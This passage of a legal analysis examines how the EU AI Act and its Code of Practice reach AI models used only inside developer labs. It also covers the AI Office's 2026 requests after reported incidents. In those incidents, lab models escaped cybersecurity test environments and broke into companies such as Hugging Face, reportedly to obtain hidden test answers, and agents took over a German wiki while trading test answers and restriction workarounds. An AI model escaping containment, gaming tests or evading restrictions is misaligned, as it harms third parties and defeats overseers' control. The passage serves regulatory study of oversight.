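The developer could avoid the model duties for B, on every reading except the one in the Commission's FAQ, by blocking access for everyone in Dublin. This would take one change to its access controls and put B in the same position as C.

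Yew and colleagues call this behaviour "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion that complies with a law's wording but defeats its purpose. They predict that some companies will keep their AI systems formally outside the EU while still profiting from its market. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. A cost of €400,000 is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, which would more likely want to avoid disclosure, delay and outside scrutiny. The predictions are hypothetical, since Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under such a new law.

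They describe three techniques for systems:

- **A human in between.** The AI runs outside the EU and gives its output to a person there, who makes the decision that affects people in the EU. The company argues that the EU received a human decision and no AI output.
- **Ordinary software in between.** Several AI models outside the EU label the contents of a video, for instance, and a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one tag. Only that tag enters the EU.
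- **Servers elsewhere.** The company runs its computations outside the EU and argues that the relevant conduct took place there.

The human technique might work for C's research results. If a researcher in California reads C's analysis, checks it and writes a separate memo for Dublin, the Dublin staff are using the researcher's work. The technique is much weaker for code, because an engineer who approves C's code still ships what C wrote. The software technique would exclude too much, because nearly all code passes through a compiler or another conventional program before customers run it. If that were enough to break the link, AI-written code would hardly ever count as output used in the EU.

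Moving servers would help B little, since Article 2(1)(b) depends on where the deployer is. Yew and colleagues mention a US case in which Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case and emphasized that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. That decision would not bind an EU court, but the court would have similar reasons to consider where the people are.

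According to Recital 22, the rule on output exists partly "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". But both the recital and the rule refer only to AI systems, and the Act has no equivalent for models. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU could argue that it is respecting a territorial limit the legislature chose, much as a carmaker need not meet EU standards for a car it sells only in Texas. The comparison is imperfect because a model kept outside the EU might still cause harm inside it if the model were stolen or escaped, for example through an attack on a Belgian hospital. The Act's definition of systemic risk takes such harm into account, but a provider has to assess that risk only once the model is on the Union market.

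Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers clarify that AI does not fall outside the Act because of human or software intermediaries or other attempts to obscure a link with the EU market. The 2026 amendment left Article 2(1)(a) to (c) unchanged.

If the company blocked its EU staff from using the model, the Dublin engineers would have to work without its best tool, and the company would have to stop them from reaching it through a colleague's account or a shared project. If the AI Office follows its FAQ, the company would also have to stop using the model on anything it sells in the EU. That is far harder than changing access rights, because companies usually build one product for the whole world. The Commission's test is therefore the hardest to avoid, and it also has the least support in the articles.

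Timing also matters, because a developer places a model on the market, or puts a system into service, when it first supplies that model or system. If the Dublin staff have already used B for a month, the developer has arguably done both, and cutting off their access would not reverse it. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act by keeping a model out of the EU has to do so from the first day of use, which may be hard when staff start using snapshots before training has finished.

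## Duties before release and for unreleased versions of a marketed model

Even if in-house use never counts as placing a model on the market, a developer can still have duties for a model that only its staff can use. The duties for models with systemic risk cover a model's whole life. Once a company sells such a model in the EU, these duties may extend to earlier and later versions that customers never receive, depending on which versions count as the same model.

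### What counts as the same model

Under recitals 114 and 115, providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model against attack, throughout its lifecycle. The Act does not define "lifecycle", so the European Commission does so in its guidelines of July 2025. The Commission accepts that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, because developers compress models, merge their weights and train new models to imitate old ones. It therefore interprets "model" broadly.

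A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, which the Commission describes as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. Small experimental runs may come before it. Any later development of the model by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same lifecycle, before or after release. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore produce new versions of a model, not new models.

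By contrast, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), concludes that later work by the original provider never creates a new model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, criticises the lack of detail about "significant change" and advises providers, as well as downstream companies, to consider whether their work has produced a new model.

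Orrick's reading is closer to the text, because the Commission applies the test of significant change only to downstream companies. But the blog also mentions institutions that quickly changed what an open model could do by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the compute. A later version can therefore differ greatly from the one the provider first assessed and still legally be the same model.

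### Versions that stay in-house

Suppose a developer releases model A in the EU in July, and A exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. In October the developer gives A another round of reinforcement learning, which makes it much better at AI research, and lets only its own staff use the new version.

The Commission does not discuss such a version, but it states that a model remains the same model "throughout its development, market availability, and use" and that providers must assess systemic risk continuously over the whole lifecycle. By inference, if the October version is still model A, and A is on the Union market, the developer must assess the October version's risks and secure its weights.

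On this inference, the duties would apply to the October version even if only staff in California could use it and none of them used it for an essential process. The duties probably don't apply to Model C, which is also confined to California, because the developer has never marketed any version of it.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) supports the inference, because two of its commitments treat versions that customers never receive as part of the marketed model. A company that signs the Code must describe the versions of a model that it markets "and/or" uses, and how their risks differ. It must normally also let outside evaluators test the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version. A developer could still object that it placed only the July weights on the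 market, since nobody outside the company has received the October ones. This objection has some force, because Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define placing on the market through supply.

Model B comes from a new pre-training run, so it has its own lifecycle, and no version of it has reached a customer. B and the October version of A could be equally capable and do the same work, yet only the October version would fall under the duties because it descends from a marketed model. To apply the duties to B, the AI Office would still have to rely on Recital 97 or the broad reading of "placing on the market". No company would pay for a run of 5×10^25 FLOP just to avoid the AI Act, but frontier labs train new base models for other reasons.

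Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is harder to classify. A lab might sell the small model and keep the large one for its own research. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but does not decide whether the two are one model. The answer could plausibly depend on whether the small model starts from the large one's weights. If it does, it looks like a later stage of the same lifecycle, and selling it could count as placing the large model on the market too. If the small model has its own pre-training run, the two are probably separate, and the lab could sell the small one while its strongest model stayed outside the lifecycle rule.

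Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models marketed before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's entire lifecycle. The broad definition of a model, which extends the duties to unreleased versions, can therefore also delay those duties. A lab that builds a powerful in-house version on an older base model could claim the extra time for the new version.

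### Whether Article 55 applies before release

The wording of Article 55 does not make any of its duties depend on a release. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the systemic risks that a provider must assess can come from a model's development as well as from its marketing or use. Most of the duties make sense for an unreleased model, and security arguably matters most before release, because a thief who steals the weights at that stage gets a model that nobody else can buy.

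Article 55 binds "providers", and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. Recital 97 also starts the duties at that point, and Article 2(8) excludes earlier development work. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* interprets the Commission as applying the lifecycle duties from the start of the pre-training run. Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: whether an in-house model falls under the Act at all, and what a provider must do before releasing a model that does.

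There are two ways to reconcile these texts. The duties may bind a company during training if it plans to market the model, so the AI Office could intervene before release. Or they may bind the company only from release, but cover what it did beforehand. Under the second reading, a company that never assessed its model's risks during training would be in breach on the day it released the model, but would never be in breach if it cancelled the release.

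The second interpretation fits the definition of a provider better, but it is much less useful for safety because a company cannot protect a model that has already been stolen. The Commission has not clearly chosen between the two interpretations. It writes that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which can happen during training, but it describes the AI Office's contact with companies at that stage as "close informal cooperation".

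### Who must notify the Commission

Article 52 is clearer about the period before release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. This normally becomes known before the model meets the threshold. Companies allocate compute in advance (Recital 112), so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

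The notification mainly contains the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Companies must count the compute they use to generate private training data with another model, including data they later discard, but they can leave out exploratory research that only informs their staff. If model B generates training data for a successor, the compute used to generate that data therefore counts towards the successor's total, but the compute used to train B does not.

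A company that estimates its model's training compute is below the threshold must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Suppose it releases a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and then uses another 2×10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for an in-house version. If both versions count as the same model, the additional training puts a marketed model over the threshold, and the company must notify the Commission even though customers still use the old version.

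A company that never intends to release its model can argue that it is not a "provider" and has nothing to notify. The literal definition supports this, but it would also mean that no company ever has to notify early, because no company has placed a model on the market before training it. For the early notification rule to have any effect, "provider" in Article 52 has to include a company that plans to place the model on the market.

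Under most of the Commission's wording, the duty to notify also depends on whether the company plans to market the model. In the guidelines, the Commission expects companies to notify it if they are training or planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". In one passage of its FAQ, it tells providers to notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", but in another it limits this to models "to be placed on the EU market". The narrower wording fits the Act better, because Chapter V regulates providers, not everyone who trains a large model.

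A company with no plan to put its model on the Union market therefore probably has no duty to notify. But under Recital 97, using a model in-house can count as placing it on the market. If a developer plans from the start to give its Dublin engineers a coding agent built on B, the Commission could argue that this is a plan to place B on the market and that the developer should have notified before pre-training began. The developer would therefore have to decide before pre-training whether Recital 97 covers B.

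Plans are also easy to change and hard for outsiders to check. The Commission does not explain what happens if a company trains a model for research and decides a year later to sell it. Counting the two-week notification period from that decision would be sensible, since the company had no duty before then. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

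Early notification also weakens the argument that the research exclusion in Article 3(63) exempts all in-house models. If the exclusion took every unreleased model out of the definition, developers would have no general-purpose model to notify the Commission about during training. The exclusion must therefore leave at least some unreleased models within Article 52.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice must do

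The Code of Practice is more specific about in-house use than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal that summer. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety and security work fits the Code. Signing is voluntary, so the list may have changed by late 2026.

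Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not reduce its duties under the Act. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

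Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk. It must take into account the models they are developing and using, as well as those they sell. Measure 1.2 requires them to assess risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle. During development, they can run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points they set in advance. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. Giving engineers access to a new model, or letting the model launch training runs, would be an obvious time to test it. Signatories must also do a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market.

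Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, market or use a model, including internally, only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that found a model too dangerous to sell would have to show that the risks of in-house use were acceptable before keeping it for its own researchers. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could describe its internal environment as less risky and apply weaker safeguards there.

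The company gives the AI Office its most detailed information in a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. For model A, the company would have to disclose in the July report that engineers had spent six months using A to build its successor. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also cover plans for the next six months, including how future versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones. Under Measure 7.5, it must cover discoveries that change the risks, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read.

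The AI Office could learn a lot about automated AI R&D from these reports, but it might receive them late. The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The Framework is due much earlier, within four weeks of the Article 52 notification, but it describes the company's procedures only in general terms.

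Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, the AI Office would mostly see the Framework and not the Model Report. That follows if in-house use does not count as placing a model on the market. But they also think that Recital 97 treats most in-house models as placed on the market, which brings them within the Act. If so, a signatory would owe a Model Report when it put the system into service. Settling the dispute over scope in favour of coverage would therefore close much of the gap in reporting.

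When signatories analyse a model's risks, they must consider its capability to automate AI R&D, one of the sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. Pistillo argues that this would matter most for in-house models, because those are the ones labs use for AI research. Testing only the public version could miss the capability the lab relies on. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including AI R&D automation, to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026.

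A signatory that ignores the Code for a model outside Chapter V breaks a voluntary promise, not the law. A signatory that already sells a systemic-risk model must still consider its unreleased models in its Framework, but this duty does not let the AI Office fine it over unreleased models that Chapter V does not cover.

### Timeline for model A

The dates below assume that A's developer has signed the Code, plans the EU release from the start and estimates before pre-training that A will need 2×10^25 FLOP. Staff in Dublin can use A from January. The third column gives the dates if the July release counts as the first placing on the market. The fourth follows Recital 97 and gives the dates if the staff's use in January counts instead.

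| Date | Event | If the July release is what counts | If use in January already counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Developer estimates A's compute | Notify the Commission by 15 September | Same |
| 13 October | Four weeks after notification on 15 September | Framework ready | Same |
| October to January | Training | Lighter tests at set points; security measures | Same |
| 15 January | Staff start using A | Same measures continue; developer decides that the risks of use are acceptable | Full assessment, Model Report, technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary and EU representative due |
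| 15 July | EU release | Everything in the January entry on the right becomes due | Model Report update due |
| October | Developer makes a stronger in-house version | Model Report update if the change is material | Same |
| 15 January, a year after first use | Six months after release | Model Report update due | Second six-monthly update due |

The legal force of the measures in the third column between September and July is uncertain. Article 52 requires notification, but the tests and the decision about acceptable risk might be binding only in retrospect. The company has promised both under the Code anyway. The six-monthly updates apply if A is among the company's most capable models on the market, unless an exception applies, for example because A's capabilities have not changed.

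Developers have to start meeting some duties before the formal deadline. The Commission expects a provider to apply its copyright policy over the model's whole lifecycle, and a developer cannot respect a website's objection to data collection after it has trained on the data. A company that expects to sell model A in July therefore has to comply with the copyright duty from the previous autumn.

Unlike Model A, Model B has no July release. If Recital 97 covers B, the developer must follow the fourth column from the start, with notification before pre-training and a full Model Report when the Dublin staff begin to use the model. If neither Recital 97 nor the broad reading covers B, the developer has none of these duties for it, however long and intensively its staff use it. The dispute therefore decides whether the AI Office ever receives a report on B, whereas for A it concerns six months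 in the life of a model that the office will eventually be able to examine.

### Assessments at fixed moments

Even a complete report can soon be out of date, which Kwon and Casper describe as the second of three gaps in the regulation of in-house AI. Rules are usually written for a stable product that a company can test, approve and review from time to time. A company has to keep a public model fairly stable because customers build on it, but an in-house system has no similar constraint. Its developer can fine-tune it on the company's own code, connect it to other models and split it into variants that develop separately. It may also move from experiment to routine use without any single moment that looks like deployment.

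They consider the EU's approach more responsive in this respect than fixed reporting dates, because it links new assessments to changes in the model. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all be grounds. The Code requires the update to come before the change only if the company puts the change on the market. This implies that purely in-house changes can also require an update, within a reasonable time.

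According to Kwon and Casper, the weakness is that the company decides what is material. It could treat each of fifty small updates as immaterial, even if together they turned a coding assistant into a capable researcher. The AI Office would have to rely mostly on the company's own account to find out.

This is a weakness, but the wording does not require the AI Office to accept such an approach. The developer has to ask whether its existing case for acceptable risk still holds, so it should compare the current version with the one it last reported on. For A, it would have to compare the October version with the one in the July report, however many minor updates came in between. The developer could also set test points that do not depend on its judgement, such as every month or every 10^24 FLOP of further training. The Code allows both kinds of trigger but requires neither.

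## The 2026 security incidents and the AI Office's first requests for information

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. At least one of those models was available only inside the company that built it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and soon had to consider how far the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that developers use only internally.

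### Which models were involved

In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to the test, and that OpenAI had confirmed two models took part. One was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, describes the other as more capable and unreleased. That is consistent with OpenAI's August technical report, which gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model available only inside the company.

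How the AI Act applies depends largely on whether Sol was already on the EU market in July. The word "flagship" and the contrast with an "unreleased" model suggest that Sol was on sale somewhere, but press accounts of the legal dispute assume that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. Both could be true if OpenAI launched Sol in Europe later than elsewhere. If Sol was already available in Europe, the usual description of the case as one about unreleased models fits only the other model.

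Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. It is less clear whether these models were used only internally than it is for OpenAI's. The unsigned article mentions an Anthropic research prototype, not planned for release, that stopped on its own. This is thin evidence that Anthropic's tests also included a model the company never meant to sell.

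On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

A different kind of incident became public on 4 September. In the spring, thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and left about 18,000 messages there. They exchanged test answers and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

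### What the AI Office asked, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before the AI Office could compel them to do so. Until it had that power, the office depended on voluntary cooperation. The Commission spent months asking to see Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June, according to The Next Web.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, as Mätzler recounts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the recipients. Some providers did not receive the safety questions because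 the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

On the same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright but sent the safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models.

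The safety questions had three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
- **External evaluation.** Companies had to describe how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.
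- **Monitoring.** The Commission asked how companies watch the use of a model once the public has access to it.

The question about containment is the most relevant to internal deployment. A company needs a sealed environment mostly while it is testing a model or letting staff try it, so the Commission evidently thinks it may ask a provider what happens before a launch. It could have asked the same question on the narrow reading of the Act, under which Chapter V covers only models that reach customers, because every large lab that received these questions presumably sells some model in the EU, and a provider's duties for a marketed model also cover its development.

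Requests about the incidents themselves came in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew wider attention to the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

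By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk, citing an article in Rapporteur, writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU suggests that the Commission considers a European link important to its case, but it may have asked only because it did not know which European organisations the agents had reached.

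Several news reports called these steps an investigation, and Constantin's article is headlined "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic". The word is fair in its ordinary sense but premature as a description of the legal procedure. A request under Article 91 gathers information and contains no accusation. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

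Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the investigations could open that month or slip to January. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will probably have to explain for the first time why it thinks the duties applied to these models.

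### Whether an escape brings testing within the Act

Lawyers and lawmakers had been asking since at least early September whether the Act's testing exclusion covered these incidents. MLex (2026) reported that some of them wondered whether the law needed an update.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from its test environment, and thought lawmakers had never envisaged rogue agents escaping during tests.

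A Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

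Scannell has the better argument about the escape itself. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and the break-in did not give Hugging Face a model it could use. The official's phrase about affecting the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition determines which risks a provider must assess, not whether a developer is a provider.

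The rule on output used in the Union would not help the AI Office much either. It covers only AI systems, and it would be odd to say that the victim of an attack is using the attacker's output.

The comparison with a virus also weakens the Commission's position. Biosafety rules require a laboratory to maintain its doors and air filters before anything escapes, and inspectors can visit when nothing has gone wrong. The official disclaimed that kind of supervision. A rule that applied only after an escape would come too late for the duties that matter most here, such as testing the model and securing the place where it runs.

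Scannell's statement is too broad, however, if it includes models already on the market. Article 2(8) excludes testing that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU when it ran a July test, the exclusion did not cover that test. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a new version, but under the Commission guidelines a new version would normally still count as the same model.

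The internal research model is more difficult, and the outcome depends on facts that only OpenAI may know:

1. If the research model came from the same large pre-training run as a marketed model, it is arguably a version of that model, and the lifecycle duties extend to it.
2. If it came from a separate run but OpenAI's staff also relied on it for their work, the AI Office could use the argument from Recital 97, which Andrš thinks may apply to such models.
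3. If OpenAI only ever tested it, Scannell is probably right and the model was outside Chapter V, whatever it did at Hugging Face.

Bloomberg's sources described another theory, under which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is more promising than the official's version because a provider must assess risks from a model's development. The breach would be running a dangerous test without adequate precautions, and the AI Office would not have to treat the escape as a kind of market launch. But the theory still requires the developer to be a provider, so it works for a marketed model or a version of one and does not change the analysis of the third case above.

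The official's position does not represent the Commission's general view of internal deployment. Under the guidelines, a model can count as placed on the market because a company uses it for an essential internal process, even if nothing goes wrong. The official mentioned no such process and required an escape with effects in the EU, a condition that does not appear in the guidelines' examples. The two positions are compatible if the official was describing when the AI Office would choose to act during testing. Neither the requests nor the interview covers an in-house coding agent that is used for a year without incident.

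### When a developer must report an incident

The AI Office's first formal record of an incident is often the company's own report. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

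OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to both the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting: If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The duty to report depends on whether the harm is of a kind the Act covers and whether the company is the provider of the model that caused it, both of which have little to do with how alarming the incident is.

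As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

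The definition mentions systems and Article 55 concerns models, but the difference matters little because a model that can attack a server is in practice part of a system.

The harm requirement is more restrictive. A break-in that exposes personal data can infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and extensive damage to servers could be serious harm to property. But an agent that leaves its test environment, browses the internet and stops may have caused none of the four harms. The Anthropic prototype that reportedly stopped on its own may be an example. Safety researchers would still want to hear about such an incident, because the next model may not stop.

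DSEwiki is a borderline case. The agents disrupted a volunteer-run website and ignored their instructions, but 18,000 unwanted wiki messages are hard to call serious harm to property. OpenAI still filed a report, and the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received it. According to PYMNTS, the Commission did not say when OpenAI had filed. If OpenAI waited until researchers were about to publish, it reported the spring incident considerably late, assuming the incident was reportable. If it filed in the spring, it was more forthcoming than the definition strictly required.

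The Code of Practice also requires its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights. The first report is due within five days. Signatories therefore have good reason to report a break-in before working out which of the four statutory harms it caused, but the Code cannot create a duty for a model outside Chapter V.

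Even very serious harm might go unreported under the Act if the model's developer does not count as its provider. Suppose that model B, the unreleased coding model, escaped from its developer's servers and shut down a hospital in Belgium. The harm would easily meet the definition. The developer would have to report it to the AI Office if Recital 97 covers B, but would otherwise have no duty to do so under Article 55. If the stronger in-house version of model A did the same thing, the incident would probably be reportable because A is on sale, assuming that A exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

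If Sol was already on the EU market, the Hugging Face incident was an easier case in this respect, because OpenAI would then have been the provider of at least one model involved. A future incident could involve only a research model unrelated to any commercial model. Labs could unintentionally make such incidents more common by running their riskiest tests on models they have decided not to sell.

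The AI Office may not hear about such incidents in any other way. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the office, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. Mätzler mentions that the office has also launched a whistleblower tool. That tool may be more useful than the reporting template for incidents inside a lab that has no legal duty to report them.

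### Powers and fines for a model that was never on the market

Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and Article 101 sets out the fines. The drafters wrote these articles for products, which is clear when one applies them to a model its developer never released.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Effect on a model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
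| Article 91 | Request documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Works normally |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or other means, including source code | Works, though the Commission needs access to the developer's internal systems |
| Article 93(1)(a) | Request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Works, but concerns mostly paperwork |
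| Article 93(1)(b) | Request risk mitigation after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | Works, and is probably the most useful |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it | Has little to act on |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Works normally |

All of this assumes that Chapter V covers the model. The powers apply to providers, so a developer that owes no model duties for B could object to an evaluation of B as well as to a fine. It would have weaker grounds for refusing a request for information. The Commission may ask for whatever it needs to assess whether a provider complies, which is hard to do without knowing which of the company's models the duties cover. A company that already sells a model in the EU would take a considerable risk by not answering.

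The risk of a fine for not answering depends on the kind of request. In EU competition law, where the term "simple request" comes from, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to such a request, but must issue a binding decision before it can fine a company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which silence leads to a second request and only then to a possible fine. But Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Article 101 supports Righini, since it lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine and does not distinguish between first and second requests. The Commission may still prefer to send a second request before imposing a fine.

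The Commission normally evaluates a model under Article 92 later, when the company's information is insufficient or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation. Officials may also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Staff answers could matter more than access to the model, because evaluators can measure its capabilities but need the engineers and their logs to learn what the company has been using it for.

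Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can do this. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even a well-staffed office would struggle to examine every model snapshot that a frontier lab's staff start using.

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Because the amount does not depend on what the model earned, the fine is as serious for an in-house model as for a product. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

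Timing may be an obstacle to penalties in the cases now before the AI Office. The model duties already applied when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their tests and when the agents took over DSEwiki, but the penalties in Article 101 did not. EU law generally forbids imposing a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a breach continued after 2 August, for instance because a company kept running dangerous tests without proper containment. The companies' answers to its question about how they have since changed their practices would help to establish whether one did.

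Withdrawal is the remedy least suited to an in-house model. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported that the EU insists the Act is powerful enough because companies face massive fines "or even bans". A ban has a clear meaning for a chatbot, but it is hard to say what a company would have to stop doing with a model that was never for sale.

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall fit in-house models poorly. Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Article 3(16) defines recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Both definitions mention only AI systems, although Article 93 applies the words to models. An in-house model has no supply chain, and its developer already has it. The closest fit is the part of the recall definition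 that covers disabling use.

If the Commission argued that the developer placed B on the market by letting its Dublin staff use it, withdrawing B would mean ending that use. The developer could comply within hours by blocking the Dublin accounts. Staff in California would keep using the same model on the same servers, and B would be just as likely to escape or be stolen as before.

Under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission could go further and request mitigations such as stronger containment, fewer permissions for the model or a halt to a particular kind of test, and it could fine a provider that refused. But it must first carry out an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the Union. If a US developer had just cut off its only European users, the Commission would also have to justify telling the company how to run a model in California.

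## Proposals to bring internal deployment clearly within the law

The Commission can probably get answers about model B, the unreleased coding model, by writing to its developer. Making the developer test, secure and report on B would be harder while those duties depend on a recital. Some remedies need no new law, which makes them the easiest to adopt but also the easiest for a developer to contest. Others would amend the Act or give officials powers that apply whether or not a model has reached the market.

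### Why the laws leave room for doubt

Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the AI Act and its Code of Practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Besides the problem of assessing models at fixed moments, they find that all four have an uncertain scope and leave regulators lacking information that only the company holds.

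The federal bill shows that a law can seem to cover in-house models and still be unenforceable against them. It would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But enforcement would start only when a model is deployed, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody. A company could use a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to automate its own research and ignore the requests for years without facing a penalty.

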